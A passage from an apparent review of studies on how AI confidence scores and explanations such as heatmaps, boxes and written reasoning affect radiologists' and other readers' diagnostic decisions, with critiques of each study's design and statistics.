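whenever s ≤ s′ and h ≤ h′. In words, the chance of cancer never falls when the score and the reader's suspicion rise. A consistent reader can then make the best possible decisions.

One way to achieve this is to calibrate the score separately at each level of the reader's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the software would show 1.5 per cent instead of 3 to a worried reader, and 4.5 per cent to one who is not worried. The software would then correct for overlap, which radiologists reading chest X-rays failed to do themselves.

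The software would need the reader's opinion first, and enough past cases for every combination of opinion and score. Collecting that many cases is very difficult when cancer is rare. If 15 of 1,000 women have cancer, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 1.5 per cent rate runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.5 per cent, which includes the biopsy threshold.

The evidence that alignment matters in practice is suggestive at best. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 answers from 471 Americans on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. People with AI outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task where alignment was best. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution.

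In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) report an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but the researchers biased which cards participants saw. In the worst-aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the AI's probability implied, participants saw too many black ones, and vice versa.

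After a poor first guess, people in the better-aligned groups reached the best choice at least 15 points more often. But the groups differed in what people knew, not in the score. When the researchers kept the biased cards and realigned the score by multicalibration, the gain was only about 2 points.

### Advice made overconfident on purpose

The theory was partly a response to a puzzling result. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people sometimes did better when the display exaggerated the AI's confidence. Using the same four everyday tasks, they first observed that people changed their response after advice only about half the time. They trained a model of this behaviour and used it to choose a transformation of the displayed number. If A is the log odds of the original advice, the display shows log odds of

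sign(A) × (α|A| + β).

A larger α makes the displayed confidence rise faster, and β sets its minimum. With β = 1, the display never shows less than 73 per cent for the favoured answer, even if the AI is almost undecided.

The researchers then recruited 50 new participants for each task and randomly showed them the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration raised accuracy in nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks in Britain, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the exaggerated advice.

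The transformation never changes which answer the advice favours, so it can only make the advice more persuasive. This helped here because the advice, which was the average answer of earlier participants, was usually more accurate than the people receiving it. On the painting task, the advice was 90 per cent accurate, compared with 64 per cent for people on their own, and the gains were larger on the tasks where the advice was more accurate. Li and colleagues used an AI that was 70 per cent accurate, and overconfidence reduced its benefit. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users and say that the method is not currently suitable for practical use.

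### What novices learned from a conservative AI

People are also miscalibrated about their own accuracy, and this affects how they use advice. In a smaller study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students adopted a conflicting AI answer 82 per cent of the time when they were least confident in their own answer and 36 per cent of the time when they were most confident. This is sensible only if they tend to be more accurate when they are more confident.

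*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an attempt to train that confidence. The participants were 300 American novices, who judged the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. After studying 40 examples, they went through three phases:

1. They judged 100 cells and learned the true answer after each.
2. They judged 100 cells and saw the AI's prediction after each, but not the truth.
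3. They judged 180 cells with neither feedback nor AI, for a bonus that rewarded accurate probabilities.

In all three groups, the AI was right about 94 per cent of the time. One group of 100 saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system because the AI had learned from human judgements. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, more than 80 per cent of which were either at most 10 per cent or at least 90 per cent. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

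The researchers measured calibration error as the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, where 0 is perfect. The original display had an error of 0.036 and the recalibrated one 0.005. Yet only the people who saw the original display improved. Their error fell from 0.063 in the first phase to 0.041 in the last, while the other two groups' errors did not change.

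The proposed mechanism is that people picked up the AI's general level of certainty. All three groups began far too sure of themselves. They classified only about 70 per cent of the cells correctly, yet almost half their answers were either 10 per cent or lower, or 90 per cent or higher. An AI that is right 94 per cent of the time can justify such answers, so its calibrated scores gave novices no reason to become less certain. The cautious scores were closer to the level of certainty that the novices' own ability warranted. On the researchers' fitted curve, ignoring a small overall bias, a novice's answer of "95 per cent" corresponded to an actual probability of about 70 per cent at the start and about 83 per cent after exposure to the cautious AI.

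The novices did not learn which cells to doubt more. Their ability to separate blasts from other cells improved no more than the other groups' did, which fits a general shift towards caution. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a similar shift in another randomised experiment, where people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed there after the AI was removed. This made most of them worse calibrated.

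This experiment tests teaching rather than assisted diagnosis. Participants never revised a judgement after seeing the AI's number, so we don't know whether the cautious display would have improved decisions made with it. The researchers also warn against secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty, and want the calibrated probability to remain available and any teaching signal to be explicit.

### What carries over to radiologists

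None of these experiments tested radiologists. The participants were online workers, students or novices, and even those in the blast-cell task had just learned what a blast looks like. The mathematical result about alignment applies to any reader, but the size of the effects may differ for radiologists.

Radiologists might gain more from a calibrated score than the people who predicted incomes did, because they often have earlier images and a clinical history that the AI lacks. In mammography, their false positives also seem to overlap with the AI's only slightly more than they would by chance. But radiologists may be no better at noticing a miscalibrated score. The participants who failed to notice one had practised with the AI, whereas radiologists can wait years to learn whether a woman they sent home had cancer.

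Radiologists may also make different kinds of errors from novices. The novices' main fault was giving answers too close to 0 and 100, while the radiologists who read chest X-rays tended to overestimate the probability of a finding. Pulling scores towards 50 per cent could help the novices, since half the cells they judged were blasts, but could make these radiologists' estimates worse.

The difference is greatest near the biopsy threshold. For a woman with a 2 per cent chance of cancer, the prospect-theory correction would display about 0.4 per cent, exaggerating the AI's confidence with α = β = 1 would display about 0.7 per cent, and tempering the score by halving its log odds would display 12.5 per cent. Under the BI-RADS table, either of the first two numbers would mean follow-up, while the third would mean category 4B. A display that helps people choose between two equally common answers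 can therefore be dangerous in screening.

The few results from clinicians are weak evidence, but they are not encouraging. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* describes 20 general physicians in Japan, half of whom took an extra step meant to calibrate their trust in an AI's diagnoses. Those who took the step were right in 41.5 per cent of cases, against 46 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with the extra step, physicians' trust was correctly calibrated in only 61.5 per cent of cases.

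In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2 per cent of readings, mostly upwards, but they changed the BI-RADS category in only 9.7 per cent. Greater confidence in an unchanged category improves calibration if the resident was right and underconfident, and worsens it if the resident was wrong. No group reread the images without AI, so a second look alone might have made the residents more confident.

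## Scores and explanations shown together

A radiologist can't check a score against the image, because no visible feature of a mammogram corresponds to a particular score. An explanation is easier to check. If the display lists a spiculated margin, the radiologist can look at the margin again. Developers who show both hope the explanation will help the radiologist decide when to believe the score, but it may also make a wrong score more convincing.

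### Three effects on a number

In the invented case, the AI calls the patch in the left breast "malignant, 82". Suppose the display also lists "irregular shape, spiculated margin", and the radiologist looks again and finds both. Cancers often have these features, so the explanation supports the number. If the display listed "oval shape, circumscribed margin" instead, the explanation would contradict the number, because those features suggest a harmless lump.

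An explanation can also make the score more convincing without providing any evidence for it. For example, a heatmap may highlight any patch the AI flags, whether benign or malignant. The radiologist sees that the AI responded to the right place and feels reassured, although the highlighting doesn't show whether the patch is cancer.

As with a score, the weight a radiologist should give an explanation depends on its likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more often the explanation looks plausible when the AI is right than when it is wrong. If the AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements with the radiologist, and its heatmap looks plausible for 90 per cent of the right verdicts and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, a plausible heatmap accompanies 63 right verdicts and 9 wrong ones. The chance that the AI is right therefore rises from 70 to about 88 per cent after a plausible heatmap and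 falls to 25 per cent after an implausible one. If the heatmap also looked plausible for 90 per cent of the wrong verdicts, a plausible one should leave the radiologist's estimate at 70 per cent.

A reader can't tell from one case which sort of heatmap this is, and researchers can find out only if they include enough cases in which the AI is wrong.

### Features that do not fit the number

Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, asked 20 radiologists from seven Dutch hospitals to assess lung nodules on seven CT scans each. The radiologists first judged each scan without the AI, then saw its output and could revise their assessment. The AI marked the nodules and classified each one as benign or malignant. All the radiologists also saw a small bar graph of the AI's confidence and a predictive value, which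 is the share of such classifications that are correct.

| Bar graph | Value beside "malignant" (PPV) | Value beside "benign" (NPV) |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Medium confidence | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| High confidence | 0.38 | above 0.99 |

Taken literally, the values mean that a "malignant" verdict with high confidence was wrong 62 times in 100, while a "benign" verdict with low confidence was right 94 times in 100. As with the "malignant, 2.4%" label described earlier, a low value seems to contradict the verdict before the radiologist has seen any explanation. The radiologists said that the values were hard to interpret. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the bar graph alone might work better, but it would hide that "high" means 0.38 for a "malignant" verdict and more than 0.99 for a "benign" one.

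Half the radiologists also saw a list of each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location. After the seven scans, this group trusted the AI less than before (p = 0.02), while the other group's trust did not change significantly. The two groups did not differ detectably in how often they changed their assessments. Together they revised the probability of cancer in 32 of 140 assessments, raising it in 24 of them, and changed the follow-up advice in 12 of the 140.

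The researchers had expected the features to raise trust. They think trust fell because the features did not consistently support the AI's predictions. Some radiologists had noticed that nodules of similar size and shape received different predictions. If so, the explanation contradicted the score, but only when radiologists compared one patient with another.

This interpretation is plausible, but it is based on comments from some of the participants. The experiment could not test it because no group saw features that consistently matched the predictions.

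Two expert radiologists had described the nodules' features by hand, but participants believed the AI had produced the descriptions. A mismatch between the features and the prediction therefore gives no information about how the network reached its prediction. Two nodules with the same diameter and margin can differ in other ways, and a network may be right to classify them differently.

The display alone could have created some of the mismatch, because it had only six possible values. A nodule just below the threshold for malignancy might get "benign, 0.94", which implies a 6 per cent chance of cancer, while a nearly identical one just above it might get "malignant, 0.25". The radiologists would see a fourfold difference in risk between two nodules for which the network had computed almost the same risk. Anyone could have noticed this discrepancy on the scans, but a list of features makes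 two nodules much easier to compare.

Ewals and colleagues add that the lower trust might be appropriate, since the AI may have been inconsistent. Their cases can't settle this because all seven patients had cancer. Suspicion was justified for every patient, even though the displayed chance of cancer never exceeded 0.38. The cases also can't show whether the features helped radiologists reject a false alarm.

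The lack of a difference in behaviour is also weak evidence that the list of features had no effect. Each group made 70 assessments, so even if these were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in how often the groups revised the probability of cancer would extend about 14 percentage points either way.

Explanations have lowered trust outside radiology too. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), clinicians rated their trust at an average of 4.62 for an AI that showed how much each feature contributed, 4.65 for one that showed its performance figures, and 4.95 for the Centor score, a familiar clinical checklist. The AI's support improved accuracy, as the title indicates, so a drop in trust doesn't necessarily mean that a display has failed.

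Clinicians seem to trust an AI only a little more when its reasons match their own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) examined images on which the clinician and the AI had made the same diagnosis. The rank correlation between trust and the overlap between the two sets of reasons was 0.087, which is statistically significant but very small.

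Radiologists who staged cancer on PET-CT scans said in interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) that one type of explanation let them verify individual lesions. It raised their confidence in the AI when it matched what they saw and lowered it when it exposed an error. An explanation has to be able to do both to count as evidence, though interviews can't establish how often this one did.

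### Whether a heatmap adds anything to a percentage

The most common explanation in imaging is a heatmap, which does not name any feature. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) tested one with four radiologists and 200 breast lesions, all in BI-RADS category 4. Biopsies had found cancer in 99 of the lesions.

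The radiologists classified mammograms cropped to the lesion as benign or malignant twice, six weeks apart. Directly after the second reading, they saw a heatmap. They then saw the AI's classification and its confidence, which the study calls certainty. They could change their answer after each step.

| Display | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
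| Heatmap | 76.3% | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Heatmap, verdict and certainty | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

The full display raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.045), and the heatmap alone had no significant effect. However, the figures for the heatmap are inconsistent. With 99 malignant and 101 benign lesions, the sensitivity and specificity in that row imply an accuracy of 76.5 per cent, not 75.3. If 76.5 is correct, about half of the total gain came before the radiologists saw the verdict. Yet Jungmann and colleagues also report that 55 per cent of the changes radiologists made after seeing only the heatmap were wrong, which should have lowered accuracy. The safest conclusion is that the heatmap's own effect was small and could have been positive or negative.

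The radiologists could not have achieved the gain from the full display by simply deferring to the AI, which was only about 73 per cent accurate on these lesions, slightly worse than they were. They changed their answers about 21 times each, and 64 per cent of the changes were right. Either the display or the second look it prompted helped them choose reasonably well when to change.

Jungmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the certainty figure, but their evidence is a questionnaire. All four radiologists said that both the verdict and its certainty affected their trust, but they split evenly on which mattered more for their final answer. They also said they tended to change their minds when the AI was 70 to 80 per cent certain and the heatmap looked plausible. The researchers did not check these recollections against the certainty displayed when the radiologists changed an answer,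 so the study does not show that certainty predicted changes of mind.

The design also could not isolate the effect of the certainty, which always appeared with the verdict and after the heatmap. The radiologists may have saved their changes for the last step because they knew more information was coming. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say that the certainty was not calibrated.

The study also reports that radiologists who scored higher on neuroticism changed their answers more often (correlation 0.98, p = 0.02), but this correlation comes from four people. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed measurements, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so one in 20 will be beyond 0.95 in either direction by chance. The researchers calculated ten correlations, for five personality traits and two outcomes, and three passed 0.95. If the ten were independent,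 there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one such result even if personality had no effect, but they are far from independent because they all describe the same four people. Experience is another possible explanation, because the two most senior radiologists were the least extraverted and improved the least.

Three of the four radiologists valued the heatmap as a check on the AI, although it had not significantly improved their accuracy. The experts Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed also wanted heatmaps. One of the AI developers said that radiologists "need to know why it flags something", and another said that a heatmap shows what the AI is looking at. Showing what the AI is looking at does not explain why it flagged something, since a heatmap centred on a harmless lump gives no reason for calling it cancer. In Jungmann and colleagues' study, the heatmaps mostly outlined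 the lesion, while the radiologists were looking for signs such as asymmetry. The images were already cropped to the lesion, so an outline may have looked plausible whatever the AI's verdict.

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong had asked specifically about heatmaps and confidence information, so it is unsurprising that both came up. The researchers showed no example screen. One radiologist described a different check. After four years with the software, she and her colleagues had learned what it often gets wrong, which neither a heatmap nor a percentage shows, and they looked at those findings again.

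### Convincing explanations for wrong advice

Location marks can do more harm than heatmaps did here. In the stepwise ultrasound experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, accuracy fell only in the stages that added the tumour's location to the probabilities. The stages came in a fixed order, however, so the location marks may not have caused the drop. Researchers have to compare explanations of right and wrong advice to find out whether marks make errors more persuasive.

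In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. The group included 132 radiologists, and most of the 220 were still residents. The advice came with a confidence percentage and an explanation. In half the design, the explanation was a box around the suspicious area of the X-ray, and in the other half it was a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, shown beside the patient's image.

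| Correct diagnoses | With a box | With an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians were significantly more accurate with a box. Much of the advantage came from two of the eight patients. For a rib fracture, 64 per cent of physicians were right with a box and 46 per cent with an example. For a hiatus hernia, the figures were 97 and 80 per cent. In the other six cases, the gap was 9 points or less. A rib fracture is easy to overlook, so the box may have helped mainly by showing physicians where to look, as a detection mark does.

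When the advice was wrong, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But only 429 readings involved wrong advice, and even if they are treated as independent, though each physician contributed several, the data are compatible with a box lowering accuracy by about 11 points. Physicians accepted wrong advice faster when it came with a box. The researchers took faster agreement as a sign that physicians trusted the advice without checking it, but a box also takes less time to examine than a second X-ray.

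The researchers drew the confidence percentage in this experiment at random from 65 to 94 per cent, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it contained no information about the patient. This makes it unusually useful for studying how people respond to numbers. It also avoids the main problem with the skin cancer and ultrasound experiments described earlier, where a high number marked an easier case. The percentage did not significantly affect how confident physicians were in their own diagnosis or how useful they found the advice.

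The AI's stated confidence seemed to change how well the explanations worked. When the AI's advice was right, radiologists did better with a box than with an example only if confidence was below 80 per cent, while other doctors did so only if it was 80 per cent or higher. The researchers suggest that radiologists were sceptical of examples shown with low confidence, and that the other doctors were especially swayed by boxes shown with high confidence.

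The explanations changed along with the confidence score. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers drew tighter boxes and chose more typical examples when confidence was high, and drew looser boxes and chose subtler examples when it was low. A radiologist who rejected a low-confidence example may have done so because it barely resembled the patient's X-ray. Although the score was random, its effect can't be separated from the effect of the explanation's quality.

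Everyone in the experiment saw an explanation, so it could not show whether a box is better than no explanation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) made that comparison by showing advice with or without annotations on the X-ray. The annotations helped physicians who were not radiologists, but all the advice was correct. Neither experiment tested the case that matters most for safety, in which the advice is wrong and some readers see no explanation.

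AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment in Milan, led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart. They worked alone in the first session, saw the AI's suggested BI-RADS-like category in the second, and saw both the category and a heatmap in the third. The researchers had secretly changed 30 per cent of the suggestions by one category. The radiologists saw the suggestion before making their own judgement in some cases and after making it in others.

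| Altered suggestions that biased the decision | Category alone | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion seen first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Suggestion seen second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The researchers call the errors in the first row automation bias and those in the second anchoring. Both rates fell by about half with heatmaps. This looks like strong evidence that an explanation can protect readers from bad advice. If heatmaps merely made the AI seem more authoritative, one would expect the rates to rise.

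The order of the sessions is another possible explanation. All six radiologists saw the heatmaps last, after they had read every mammogram twice and worked through 60 altered suggestions. They may have become warier of an AI that often seemed to be one category off, and a month's gap would not have prevented that. The researchers could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from that of the order by showing heatmaps to half the radiologists in the second session. Their statistical model gives a smaller effect than the counts do. For automation bias, the adjusted odds ratio is 0.56, compared with 0.38 from the counts, where 1 would mean no effect.

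The way the researchers produced the errors may also have made the heatmaps seem more helpful than they would be with real errors. They altered the suggested category, but a heatmap computed by the network would presumably still have reflected its original output. If the network had found nothing suspicious and the researchers raised the category, the radiologist would have seen a worrying suggestion beside an unremarkable heatmap. When a network makes a genuine mistake, the same faulty calculation produces both the category and the heatmap, so they are more likely to agree. The experiment probably shows that an explanation helps when it contradicts the advice, which may happen less often with real errors.

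AuntMinnieEurope describes a display with a category and a heatmap but mentions no number, so the study is not evidence about scores. The researchers suggest that some remaining errors may have occurred because radiologists gave too much weight to the AI's confidence, but the AI could have seemed confident to them without showing a percentage.

When they saw the AI's suggestion first, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7 per cent of the altered suggestions, compared with 30.0 per cent for the most experienced. With two radiologists in each group, the difference is seven readings out of 60. The researchers recommend that radiologists record their own impression before seeing the AI's. But the rates in the two rows of the table are nearly the same, so judging the mammogram first seems to have done little to stop these radiologists from following altered suggestions.

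### Explanations that give reasons

A heatmap rarely gives the reader anything to argue with, but some systems explain their number in a form that a radiologist can accept in part. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound*, built a network that compares a new lesion with stored examples of benign and malignant lesions. The network measures how similar the lesion is to each example and multiplies the similarity by a weight to get a contribution. The sum of these contributions determines the probability of malignancy. If L is the total in favour of malignant minus the total in favour of benign, the display shows

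p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L)).

For example, L = 1.5 gives a probability of 82 per cent. Suppose one match with a malignant example adds 1.0 to L, and the radiologist thinks the example looks nothing like the patient's lesion. Without that match, L would be 0.5 and the probability 62 per cent. The radiologist can see roughly how much the probability depends on a comparison they reject.

In this system the explanation always fits the probability of malignancy because the probability is calculated from it, so the fit is no evidence that the network is right. If the network wrongly judges that a benign lesion resembles a malignant example, that example's contribution and the probability will both be too high. Radiologists can get evidence only by comparing the lesion with the example themselves.

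Yan and colleagues gave radiologists the probability and six contribution scores together in a test with 120 lesions, half of them malignant. The three junior radiologists tended to perform better with the system, while the three senior ones became more confident. The seniors may have become more confident because the explanations supported judgements that were already right, or only because the explanations made the number look authoritative.

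Language models can produce written explanations for their answers. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three GPT-4 output formats, none of which was designed around a confidence score. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
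|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (p = 0.150) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (p = 0.446) |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation (p = 0.040). The lists of five diagnoses helped least even though they were slightly longer than the step-by-step answers, so length alone does not explain the difference.

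Some of the difference may come from the advice itself. The step-by-step answers were right for 16 of the 20 patients and the brief ones for 15. One more correct answer would have raised accuracy by 5 percentage points if every radiologist had followed it and would otherwise have been wrong. The list format was at a greater disadvantage, since its first diagnosis was right for only 13 patients. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have had to keep the diagnosis the same and change only the text around it.

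Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. That may be true, but the advice was right four times out of five, so physicians would also do better on average if step-by-step text only made them more likely to follow it. Fluent reasoning can support a diagnosis when the physician checks each step against the image, but without that check it can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

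### Why the results differ

The experiments had different results partly because their explanations related to the advice in different ways. The last column of the table lists the most likely effect in each experiment.

| Experiment | Number on display | What the researchers compared | Likely effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewals and colleagues | PPV or NPV, for everyone | With and without a list of features | Contradicts the number |
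| Jungmann and colleagues | AI confidence, after the heatmap | No AI, heatmap, full display | Supports the number or lends it authority |
| 220 physicians, chest X-rays | Random percentage, for everyone | Box or example image | Supports right advice, lends authority to wrong advice |
| Six radiologists in Milan | None described | Category with and without a heatmap | Contradicts altered suggestions |
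| Yan and colleagues | Probability of malignancy | Reading without and with AI | Supports the number or lends it authority |
| Spitzer and colleagues | None | No AI and three written formats | Supports the diagnosis or lends it authority |

The two results that seem furthest apart may reflect the same response. Explanations lowered trust in the Dutch experiment and reduced the number of bad suggestions that radiologists followed in Milan, probably because in both studies they gave radiologists a reason to doubt the AI. The Dutch researchers measured an attitude, using a set in which every patient had cancer, so doubt had little chance to be useful. The Milan researchers planted errors, so doubt was often the right response.

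Reviews that count how often explanations raise trust combine these situations, although higher trust is an improvement only if it is greater when the AI is right than when it is wrong. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) found a significant positive association between explanations and trust in four of seven imaging studies, limited or no effect in two and no clear result in one. One of the seven asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations increased their trust, but did not test whether their decisions improved.

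How much an explanation helps also depends on what the reader lacks. A box helps someone who has overlooked a fracture, but does little for someone who has seen it and is unsure what it is. In Jungmann and colleagues' study, the lesion was already in the centre of a cropped image, so a heatmap could add almost nothing about its location. The diagnoses in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment depended on combining a patient's history with the images, and written reasoning suits that task better than a coloured overlay. The earlier experiments with students support this, since probabilities helped them recover from more of the AI's errors than written explanations did in one task, and from fewer in another.

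Researchers who want to know how an explanation changes the effect of a score need four groups that all see the same verdict: one with nothing else, one with the score, one with the explanation and one with both. If A is the accuracy in each group, the quantity to estimate is

(A_both − A_explanation) − (A_score − A_verdict).

A positive result means that the score is more useful with an explanation than without one. None of the six experiments had all four groups. The calculation should cover right and wrong advice separately. The wrong advice should be the AI's own mistakes, shown with the explanations it generated for them, because a heatmap generated for a correct verdict makes the error too easy to catch.

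## How scores steer attention, and what happens when they are wrong

In screening, the AI's marks and scores can affect a reading before the radiologist weighs any score, because they influence where the radiologist looks and for how long. In the invented case, an 82 beside the dense patch would draw the radiologist's eyes to the left breast. If the AI had scored the patch at 5 and displayed nothing, the radiologist might have moved on sooner and never seen it. What the radiologist sees shapes the BI-RADS category, which in turn shapes the decision about a biopsy, and a wrong score can do harm at any of these steps.

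### Where radiologists look

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. When a radiologist opened an examination, the Transpara software displayed only the examination's risk band, one of the four described earlier. Clicking then added marks with a score for each region, and the colour of each score showed its band, such as red for very high and yellow for intermediate.

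| Average | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Breast area covered by the gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until first look at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent a second longer on the cancers. They did not reach the cancers any sooner, probably because they began with their usual search and clicked to see the AI's marks later.

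In Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), radiologists read low-band examinations faster with AI (20.1 seconds, versus 25.1 without) but medium-high-band examinations more slowly (47.2 seconds, versus 36.7 without). The average reading time doesn't show this difference between bands. The same examinations appeared in both conditions, so easier images can't explain the changes in reading time. Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured radiologists, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look.

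The eye tracker also helped show why radiologists missed cancers. The researchers called a miss a search error if the radiologist never looked at the cancer, a recognition error if they looked for a second or less, and a decision error if they looked for longer and still did not recall the woman. There were 165 misses without AI and 115 with it. The published percentages imply that search errors fell from about 21 to 10, recognition errors from about 50 to 24, and decision errors only from about 94 to 81. The AI therefore seems to have helped more with noticing cancers than with judging them, although the change in the mix of errors could be due to chance.

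All the radiologists read without AI first and with AI at least 52 days later. Familiarity with the images or the task could have narrowed their search even if the display had no effect. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite order. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspected nodules and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The boxes carried no scores. On images where a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs with boxes than without, and took 4.9 seconds longer.

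Matsumoto and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction between the two results to differences between the tasks. But in both experiments, radiologists covered less of the image in the second session, whether or not that session included AI, so familiarity could explain both results. Familiarity can't easily explain why radiologists spent about a second longer on the lesion with AI, since this happened in both experiments despite the opposite session orders. The evidence that marks keep a radiologist's attention on a lesion is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduce the search elsewhere.

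### Mammograms that the AI scored badly

The Dutch experiment reveals little about the effect of wrong scores because its AI was so accurate. The AI's AUC was 0.99, higher than the radiologists achieved with its help. No cancer was scored in the low band, and no healthy woman was scored in the very high one. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe wrote that the readers apparently "could have had more faith in this AI".

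Only eight examinations had clearly unhelpful scores. Four were cancers scored in the intermediate band, and radiologists recalled these women in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 with it. The other four were women without cancer whose scores fell in the medium-high band, and radiologists correctly cleared them in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 with it. These changes are far too small to establish anything, but readings of individual cases changed more. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled a 50-year-old woman with an ill-defined cancerous mass when they read without AI, but only four did after the AI rated her examination intermediate.

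Gommers then ran an experiment with many more wrong scores. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, again half with cancer. She counted a score as wrong if a cancer scored below 43 or a healthy woman scored 43 or more. This version of the software displayed no marks below 43, so when it missed a cancer, the radiologists saw a "low" examination with nothing marked.

| AUC | Examinations with right scores | Examinations with wrong scores |
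|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1 | 0 |
| Radiologists without AI | 0.899 | 0.383 |
| With the band, and marks on request | 0.967 | 0.230 |
| With the band and marks at once | 0.970 | 0.213 |

The figures for the AI alone follow from how Gommers sorted the examinations. Among those with wrong scores, every examination with cancer scored lower than every one without, so the AI's AUC had to be 0. With AI, the radiologists' performance moved towards the AI's, improving where its scores were right and worsening where they were wrong. Whether they saw the marks at once or had to ask for them made almost no difference.

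The 0.383 means that even without AI, the radiologists usually rated a healthy woman in this group as more suspicious than a woman with cancer. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have done about as well here as on the other examinations. Mammograms that mislead the AI evidently mislead radiologists too, much more than the earlier comparison of false positives in mammography suggests. This makes it hard for radiologists to correct a wrong score, because their own impression often agrees with it.

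The bands and marks both depended on the score, and radiologists never saw the display both with and without numbers. The experiment shows what happens when the whole output is wrong, but we don't know how much of the harm came from the number.

### Why missed cancers did more harm than false alarms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of the AI's missed cancers and false alarms separately. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit's software, which marked every region that scored 10 or more and showed the score as a percentage. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was often wrong. It correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14, and it raised false alarms on 14 healthy women and correctly cleared the other 6.

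| Examinations | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 false alarms by the AI | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

When the AI missed the cancers, the median reader found between 5 and 6 of the 14, down from about 10. When it raised false alarms, the median reader correctly cleared more of the healthy women, between 5 and 6 instead of 3, although false alarms might be expected to persuade readers to recall them.

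In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area, and reviewed false marks quickly and superficially. The two errors might work differently because a false mark shows readers where to look, so they can inspect the area and reject it. When a mark is missing, they can catch the error only by continuing a search that seems unnecessary.

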